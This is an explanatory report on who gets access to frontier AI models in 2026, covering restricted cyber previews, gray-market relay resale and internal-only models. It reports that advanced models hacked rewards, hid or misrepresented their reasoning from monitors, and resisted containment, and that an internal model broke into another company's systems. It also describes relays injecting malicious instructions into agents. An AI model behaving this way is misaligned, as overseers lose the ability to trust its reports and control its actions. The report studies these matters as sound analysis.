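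The developers also announced no requirement for partners to report misuse, leaked passwords or harm to others, though their private contracts may contain one. A developer can partly compensate by monitoring how customers use a hosted model. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and later applied the same default to its Mythos models. Monitoring may work better than asking users to report on themselves, but it leaves only the developer checking for problems.

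Anthropic has since moved from invitations to applications. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three tiers of access, and moved existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier. A similar programme admits researchers in the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest Mythos model is available to vetted organisations through these programmes for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price set in April. An application system is fairer than private invitations because a small firm without contacts at Anthropic can ask for access, though the company still decides who gets it.

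### Whether investors or rich individuals gained places

The publicly named users of Mythos Preview include no hedge fund, specialist trading firm, venture capital fund or private individual, and there is no report of anyone buying a place. Most people who used the model got access through their jobs at the chosen organisations.

Banks are a partial exception, because JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the others trade in financial markets. A bank could in principle use a model that finds hidden flaws in other companies' software to bet against those companies. But the reports describe banks using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and nobody has shown that any of them traded on what it found.

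Four of the launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so before April. This does not show that they were chosen because they invested. A large part of the world's computing runs on their products, so any sensible list of defenders would have included them. But Anthropic was choosing among organisations with which it had financial ties, and it published no rule for handling such conflicts when it launched the programme.

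The incomplete lists also limit what outsiders can conclude. Anthropic left more than 40 organisations unnamed in April, and OpenAI named none of its roughly 20, so the public would not know if a well-connected fund was among them.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw against people who have installed the fix. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can fix many of these flaws before criminals have an equally good tool. In June, Anthropic expected that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

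The early results support this argument. By June 2, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Everyone who updates Firefox benefits from those repairs, including people who will never use Mythos. By contrast, a dose of ZMapp could help only the patient who received it. Unequal access is easier to defend when the people who have it use it to protect everyone else.

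However, finding a flaw does not fix it, so the benefit is smaller than one might expect from the number of flaws found. Anthropic itself says that the slow part is now checking, disclosing and patching what the models find. The benefit is also less widely shared when the software is private. For example, a bank that repairs its own payment system protects only its own customers.

The lead also didn't last long. On June 26, less than 12 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with that model on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. A head start that short can help browser maintainers, who can send an update to most users within days, but it helps a water company much less if its control systems are decades old and hard to take offline.

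Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, its roughly 200 partners in June were 0.1% of them. RUSI's commentary adds that attention to the most advanced models may distract organisations from basic precautions, such as secure logins and staff training on fraudulent e-mails.

On balance, the argument justifies a short head start for the people who maintain widely used software. It supports the GPT-5.6 preview much less, because the public does not know who the partners were and so cannot tell whether they were defenders, and OpenAI complained that the arrangement kept defenders out.

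### Secret criteria and commercial advantage

The executive order lets the government set the threshold for a covered model in secret. A published test could show foreign governments what American agencies can do, and developers could train their models to fall just below the line. RUSI points out that the EU has taken a more open approach. The EU's AI Act gives its AI Office published legal powers to request information about a general-purpose model and to evaluate it with the help of independent experts.

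The government could keep its benchmark classified and still publish the rules for choosing who gets a covered model and offer a way to challenge a refusal. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warn that without these safeguards, officials could discriminate between companies and leave those refused access with no legal recourse. One of them, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos.

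Early access can also be worth a lot of money. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and both could use Mythos months before smaller competitors outside the programme. They may have been good choices, since they protect many customers. But each can also tell buyers that it had the best model first, and rivals cannot match that claim by doing better work.

Restricting access may also benefit the developer, because calling a product too dangerous to sell advertises how powerful it is. Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Altman runs a competitor, and the flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox were real. Anthropic also gave up sales by holding the model back and paid for much of its early use. Anthropic probably did benefit from the marketing, but that does not show that it invented the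 danger.

### Countries left out

Within ten days of the April announcement, the Indian payment firms One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs had pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). But Anthropic's regional head promised British banks access within days, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

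Security alone does not easily explain the difference in access between British banks and Indian payment firms, since hackers attack both. The June expansion to more than 15 countries reduced the problem. Ten days later, the directive showed that Washington could undo such progress in one evening without giving even allies a say.

RUSI expects this to push other governments towards models that the United States cannot switch off. The European Commission has announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies that includes BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Building one is expensive and may take years. Downloading an open-weight model from China is cheaper, and Singapore's national AI programme has done this with Alibaba's Qwen. If many countries do the same, American restrictions will have moved users to models that American developers cannot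 monitor.

### Companies that bargain alone

RUSI regards capture as the most serious risk, meaning that governments could shape what AI companies offer because each company negotiates alone and no common standard defines what it may refuse. Anthropic was especially exposed. The Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. In June, the company lost the use of its two newest models by letter, without a prior hearing.

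When the controls ended, Anthropic announced commitments to the government. It would give officials earlier access to some models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, provide significant computing power for their tests, and share its threat reports with them before publication. Anthropic described some of these commitments as a continuation of earlier work, and together they may well make its models safer. But Anthropic was not negotiating freely, because it had just lost its main product, and outsiders can't tell which commitments it would have made anyway.

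Developers may also influence the government's testers. CAISI is supposed to judge the models independently, yet OpenAI's experts were on hand while it tested GPT-5.6, and Anthropic is offering computing power for government evaluations. Testers need some help from developers, who know their models best, but testers who come to depend on that help may find it harder to give a developer bad news.

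Anthropic says officials should be able to block an unsafe release under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that the same rules should apply to every frontier developer. OpenAI has asked for a "repeatable process". Both companies would benefit from predictable rules, so their requests are partly self-interested, but such rules would also give organisations left off an access list a basis for appeal.

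## Unauthorised resale of access to American AI models

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI picked the first users of some models by name, but they could not tell who in China was using the models they already sold elsewhere. Both companies ban the use of their models in China, and resellers get around the ban by selling access without the developer's permission. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan.

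Resellers generally offer models that the developer has released in other countries, so resale rarely provides early access in the strict sense. But any restricted release depends on the developer knowing who its users are, and resale defeats that safeguard.

### Why the developer sees only the reseller

The trade has four main parties. The developer sells access through accounts. An account supplier obtains accounts in bulk. The reseller pools these accounts behind a relay, a server that forwards requests. The buyer pays the reseller and never deals with the developer.

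*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some accounts come from free credits, unused allowances or student discounts, and others from stolen credit cards. Reselling access to a genuine subscription is gray-market activity, while selling a stolen login is black-market activity.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on the security of relays, explains how a request travels:

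1. The buyer's software sends the request to the relay, with a key that the relay's operator issued.
2. The relay picks an account from its pool and attaches that account's credentials.
3. The developer's servers answer what looks like a request from the account holder.
4. The relay passes the answer back and records the usage for billing.

The developer still receives the text of each request, so its filters can refuse a dangerous question. But it can no longer connect a series of requests to one person, because resellers may put several customers on one account and spread one customer's requests over many accounts. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, warns that this mixing can make malicious activity hard to detect.

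The reseller can monitor individual users in a way the developer cannot. According to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026), the latest version of the most common relay program includes billing for each user and a feature for auditing prompts.

*Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) notes that companies also run relays to store repeated answers and cut costs. A developer that blocked every relay would cut off some legitimate customers.

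### Prices and scale

Buyers in China can get access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's investigation for the think tank ChinaTalk. DeepLearning.AI cautions that the investigation rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

Google's threat intelligence team found even larger discounts on criminal markets, where sellers offered access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for up to 97% off. The Financial Times reported this on September 26, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). The team's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that sales of stolen logins had clearly increased in 2026. He worries that attackers now pay far less for AI than the defenders who must use the same tools against them.

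The two discounts apply to different goods, so they are not evidence that prices fell between spring and autumn. Qian studied a semi-public trade with many sources of accounts, while Google's researchers studied criminal markets.

Two counts of relays from the security firm Team Cymru appeared in September. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and their total later passed 80,000. Cimpanu's headline uses the first count and Markovic's uses the second. The higher total probably reflects further searching, since the trade almost certainly did not grow sevenfold in a few weeks.

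Neither figure is a count of customers. In one group of 304 relays hosted in the United States, the researchers saw connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. An address might belong to one person or a whole office. The researchers analysed the use of only a sample of 100 relays, which mostly carried traffic from China to Western AI services. Still, nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two related programs, and 15 of the newer program's 26 commercial sponsors sell access to AI models through relays.

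Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru could not read the traffic. The imbalance might come from large-scale automated querying, but ordinary coding tools also send much more text than they receive, because they resend parts of a program with each question.

### Buyers who are mostly not rich

Rich patients such as Bryan Johnson pay extra for experimental medicine, but resale makes AI access cheaper, and most known buyers have ordinary jobs. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes academics and engineers who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the addresses of 17 resale services in code published with 187 research papers. Most of the people who wrote those papers worked in places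 such as China, where developers restrict access.

The largest alleged buyers are companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said a single proxy network had managed over 20,000 accounts. Some critics called the complaint hypocritical because AI developers commonly train on other people's copyrighted work. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misread the trade as a tool of a few laboratories, when it rests on a much larger public market.

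A control aimed only at wealthy users would miss nearly all of these buyers. Checking only the highest-spending accounts might miss the companies too. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without attracting attention.

Resale may make access fairer, since it lets a student in China use a model that the developer would not sell them. But it also makes oversight harder, because a developer that cannot distinguish the student from a criminal gang cannot cut off the gang without also cutting off the student.

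### What buyers may get for their money

Some buyers get a different model from the one they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models through each of three popular services and compared the answers with "fingerprints" of known models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested more services with questions that the genuine model could usually answer but cheaper ones often could not.

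| | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Services tested | 3, chosen partly for popularity | 20, not a random sample |
| Models | 8, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 |
| Result | 11 of 24 service-and-model pairs failed the fingerprint check | 9 of 20 services gave answers that differed from the developer's |
| Main limit | A fingerprint supports an identification but does not prove it | A difference could come from changed settings instead of another model |

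In Zhang and colleagues' tests, "GPT-5" from two services resembled GLM-4, a small model that anyone can download. One service's "GPT-5-mini" looked like the full GPT-5, so not every mismatch cheated the buyer. The fingerprint method wrongly flagged only 3% of honest cases in a controlled trial, so false positives are unlikely to explain all 11 failures.

In the most alarming result, Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the three services. The fingerprint at all three services matched Gemini-2.5-flash, so they may have supplied the right model and somehow impaired it, although DeepLearning.AI's article presents the result as a case of model swapping. Impairment would be just as bad for anyone who relied on the medical answers.

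Low prices are a warning sign, though not a reliable one. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten services that charged less than the developer and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few services, a gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six services again. A service that passes may still cheat occasionally. In simulations that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

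Extra input tokens can also cancel a buyer's discount. For identical requests, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developer did, and Wu and colleagues confirmed that at least one charged for the extra. If a service charged a tenth of the official price per token but billed for 60,000 extra tokens on a 1,000-token question, the input would cost about six times as much as it would from the developer.

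The relay handles every prompt and answer in readable form, so its operator could copy a company's source code or a patient's medical history. DeepLearning.AI's article, drawing on the ChinaTalk investigation, reports that some operators sell copied conversations as training data. Nobody has measured how many do this, and tests like Wu and colleagues' cannot detect the copying, because a relay can store a conversation and still return the right answer.

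The danger is greater for buyers who let an AI agent act on their computers, because a relay could alter the agent's instructions. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 relay services, which found that nine inserted malicious instructions and 18 misused login details that passed through them. Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers, but they sent only harmless, one-off requests.

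A cheated buyer has little recourse. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, and four of the 17 have since closed.

### Regional limits and account bans

Regional limits do not stop resellers. The developer checks where a request comes from, but the reseller's relay gives the request an address in a permitted country. The limits also create much of the demand, because people in China who would pay the official price cannot buy access from the developer.

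Large companies may have a lawful alternative to buying resold access. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. So a regional limit can shut out a Chinese student while a subsidiary of one of China's largest technology companies remains a customer.

A reseller who loses an account to a ban can replace it and keep selling. The ban interrupts service, and finding a new account costs money, but some sellers advertise "guaranteed access" and replace banned logins at no extra charge, according to IT之家's summary. Bans might still work if they raised resellers' costs enough to eliminate the discount, but discounts of 90% or more suggest that they have not.

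Blocking relays targets the intermediary more directly, because one relay can serve many buyers. Team Cymru has given the addresses it found to the affected AI developers. But the first 10,867 relays were spread across 457 networks, and no company hosted more than about 11% of them. Developers would have to keep searching, because an operator can rent another server.

### Identity checks

An identity check verifies the person who opens an account, who in this trade is often an account supplier. DeepLearning.AI's article describes brokers who create false credentials and suppliers who exploit people for their biometric data, such as face scans. Even a perfect check would show only that a real person had opened the account, not who used it later. To detect resellers, developers also have to monitor whether an account's use fits the customer they verified.

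Identity checks burden honest customers, who may have to hand over a passport and a face scan to get help with a spreadsheet. Some people have no suitable documents. The developer or a contractor would then hold proof of customers' identities alongside their conversations about illness, debts or politics, and a leak could be disastrous for a dissident. Stricter checks may also make verified identities more valuable to brokers, giving them more reason to exploit poor people. DeepLearning.AI's article objects that restrictions can fail to stop determined actors while harming legitimate developers and researchers.

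This objection is convincing against checking every user of an ordinary chatbot. It is weaker for a model that can break into computer networks, because such a model has fewer users and could do much more harm to strangers. Knowing too little about users also causes problems, as Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

### Legal action against resellers

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that Washington has the tools to pursue the resellers themselves. This is the right target, since resellers can simply replace the accounts they lose to bans. The difficulty is that an office in Beijing is beyond the reach of American law. But the 304 relays that Team Cymru studied were on servers rented from a few hosting companies in the United States. A court could order those companies to shut down the relays and disclose who was paying for them.

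In June 2026 Just Security, a national security law publication, published a proposal to use the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, and a new sanctions order against those responsible for distillation. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), such measures could hurt a large company like Alibaba, which Anthropic accused that month of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. But they would work poorly against unidentified resellers.

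Private lawsuits have the same limit. Cimpanu reports that a California court ordered two software companies to stop collecting LinkedIn profiles in bulk, which LinkedIn said they did through millions of accounts. Those accounts closely resemble a reseller's pool. Even though LinkedIn could name the companies and their chief executives, it waited about 11 months for the order.

The US Commerce Department's newest rule addresses another gap, remote access to advanced chips and servers. The department's export control bureau announced it on November 15 (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence to provide "significant" computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China. This may make it harder for a Chinese developer to rent chips to train a model. The bureau's announcement does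 not mention people who resell access to someone else's model.

China could reach the sellers more easily. Zhang and colleagues point out that the resellers break Chinese rules on AI services as well as the developers' terms, and only one of the 17 services had a valid company registration there. Taobao could remove the advertisements, much as Google once removed those of stem cell clinics, and WeChat and Alipay could refuse the payments. But the Chinese government has little reason to enforce an American ban against its own researchers and programmers.

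## AI models used only inside the companies that build them

Preview partners and resellers' customers have to wait until a developer offers a model to someone outside the company. The developer's own staff can use it as soon as the company makes it available internally, which may be months earlier, and they can also use models that the company never sells. They don't have to buy access, cross a border or go through a reseller. The most privileged users of AI may therefore be the employees, executives and owners of the companies that build it. However, the public evidence mostly concerns employees using models at work, rather than wealthy people who want a model for their own purposes.

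### What staff do with unreleased models

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task with little supervision. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to sell.

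Much of this work can help the company build its next model. A bank with early access to Mythos could repair its own software, but a developer can use an internal model to write training code, run experiments and produce training examples for its successor. Early access may therefore help the developer get a better model sooner.

That gives a company a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) made this argument a year earlier, saying that a developer has little reason to sell its competitors a tool that could speed up their research. At the time, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, but would not release it for months. Google's engineers had a coding assistant trained on the company's private data that was unavailable to outsiders.

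*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians elsewhere who had worked on the problem for decades could not buy access to that model.

Models that a company uses only internally can also harm outsiders. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in July, and that a model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role.

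### How far ahead the insiders are

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills, for her November 24 report, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" doesn't specify how large the difference was.

Anthropic was more restrained in its August report, which described Model 2 as noticeably better at many internal tasks but a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic was also less confident in this assessment than in previous reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. The two accounts are three months apart and may both be right, but they suggest that even the companies have trouble judging how large the gap is.

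The delay before outsiders learn about a model or can use it is easier to measure. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders for the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives some examples. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Anthropic published test results for Mythos about a month after staff began using it, long before most outsiders could try it.

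Buck and Anders guess that working at a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They count only information useful for making AI safe, and exclude the benefit of using the models. They also compare insiders with a well-connected outside researcher who hears industry gossip. A hospital manager or legislator would be much further behind.

They expected competition to shorten the lead, because a company that withholds a good model loses customers. But they also said this could reverse, because a company whose AI sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead would be under less pressure to release anything.

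METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has since found signs of such a speed-up. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, examined internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right.

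Part of the estimate comes from an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR also used evidence that it could not publish. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

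METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was much less convinced by staff's claims about their own productivity. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. The models were not improving 12 times faster, partly because an engineer who writes code more quickly may still have to wait for the same training run.

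When a developer works faster, the same delay leaves outsiders further behind. Suppose they are 2.5 months behind. If the developer is working at twice its old pace, it makes progress in that time that used to take five months. At METR's lowest and highest figures, 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, that progress would have taken about three months and seven and a half months. The gap can therefore grow even if the company releases its models as promptly as before.

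### Whether to keep the best models inside

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest models, according to Mills's sources. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

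One reason for the concern is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests as it learns by trial and error. A capable model may discover that cheating also earns the reward. Another reason is that, according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Researchers have relied on models to write out their reasoning so that a monitor can check it for signs of trouble.

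One compromise under discussion is for companies to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. They might then sell products built with the models, for example in science or business, without letting customers use the models directly.

Keeping a model internal would help against misuse by outsiders, because a criminal cannot send requests to a model that is not on sale. It does much less about a model that its developer cannot control, which would still be working with the company's code and computers, and perhaps helping to train its successor. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

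Internal-only use would also make a temporary privilege permanent. Even an ordinary safety delay prolongs that privilege. OpenAI had a good reason to slow the release of its Astra model in August, since it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, but the delay gave insiders exclusive or nearly exclusive access for longer. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An executive who keeps a model internal does not have to make that choice openly, because the company can profit from the model without selling it.

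OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is one of the closest looks outsiders have had at a developer's internal progress, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. The evaluators say that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

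METR could describe the missing evidence only in general terms. According to Bot Mutiny, that evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know the conclusion and the kinds of evidence behind it, but cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

METR also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew this part of the study partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Outsiders would very much like to know that division because it would show how a company that calls for caution actually uses its resources.

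Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster, according to Brinsa. This is a better reason than embarrassment, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing those details could make the world less safe. But the same reason would justify hiding almost anything important about the company's progress, and Anthropic decides when it applies.

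The study came after more limited reviews, and the terms of three of them show how much depends on what the company agrees to.

| METR review, 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release, September 1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
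| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October 20 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Pace of research, November 5 | About 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

The details of the September review come from METR (2026), and those of the October review come from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the strongest formal power over the October review but did not use it to remove anything. That review was also based on a single document, so there was less to remove. METR had deeper access in November, so it could say more, and there was more for Anthropic to redact.

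The November work still gave the public information it would not have gotten from Anthropic. In August, the company's public risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the company was to the threshold of two.

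The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for any future access, which is a harder problem to remove. It acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

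### The law on models that nobody sells

The EU, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but the laws differ on when they cover a model used only inside the company that built it.

**European Union.** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market. Andrš warns against assuming that a model is exempt because the company never sells it. The Act's introductory text suggests that a model is outside the rules only if it meets three conditions: the company uses it purely for internal processes, those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights.

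Model 2 shows why the answer is uncertain. If staff used such a model to write the software behind a chatbot sold in Europe, or to generate the chatbot's training data, a regulator could argue that the internal model was essential to the product. The company could reply that the work was research and development, which the Act largely exempts before a model reaches the market. Kwon and Casper's warning that research exemptions have unclear boundaries applies here.

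If the Act does cover a model, the company that built it has extra duties when the model poses "systemic risk." The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

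California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of those risks, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. Buck and Anders mention these reports as a weak form of transparency that already exists.

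SB 53 has two large gaps. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a model like Model 2 would not trigger the requirement. The summaries of risk from internal use are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public has no right to see them, although officials can.

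The duty to report incidents is narrow too. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under the law, an event is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company that hurts nobody might not have to be reported.

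New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The agreed version gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so companies had no duty to report under it during the events of 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | When |
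|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a covered model with systemic risk | That the model has reached the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act | The same provider | Serious incidents | AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
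| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 |

The federal government may try to override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a company that stopped reporting because of the order alone would be taking a risk. Congress could override the state laws by passing a federal one, and a court could block a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

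The federal government's voluntary early access to models under the June 2026 executive order mostly doesn't cover internal use. The order times this access from a model's release to other partners, and a model that the company never intends to share has no such date.

California's reports are probably the most useful of these measures for internal models, because they do not depend on a release or an accident. But the summaries are due only every three months. At the pace METR described, staff could start using a model and use it to help build its replacement before the next summary was due. The summary would also cover only catastrophic risk, so the company would not have to report how many people used the model or what they gained from it.

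### Giving outside researchers the same tools

Some safety researchers want outsiders to have access comparable to that of a company's own staff. These outsiders could use the strongest models to speed up their own research, or study how the models behave.

The argument for letting outsiders use unreleased models is that these models speed up research. If a developer's engineers can run many more experiments with an unreleased model, while an independent safety group has only an older public one, models may become more capable faster than anyone can check them. Outsiders could hire more people to compensate, but few can afford to hire on the scale of a leading developer.

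To study a model well, researchers may need more access than a customer gets, such as the ability to train it further, examine its internal workings or remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models says that evaluators should, where appropriate, get the version with the fewest safeguards. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that access is not enough if evaluators lack the right expertise, and that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one with better software around it.

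METR argued in January 2025 that testing models just before release is an inadequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it. Its later work supports the case for giving outside evaluators access. In 2026 METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood. Both times, the evaluators found weaknesses that were new to them, at companies that employ many security specialists.

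The main objection is security, because an unreleased model is worth stealing and each person with access gives attackers another possible route to it. AI Frontiers notes that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that a US government employee accidentally exposed at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. The outsiders who seem to have gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day had a contractor's help. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

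These examples justify strict conditions, but not excluding everyone. If 2,000 employees can use a model, admitting 50 vetted researchers adds 2.5% to the number of people with access. Those researchers can work on the company's premises, using its equipment, as Anthropic arranged for METR. Handing over the weights is much riskier, because the company cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

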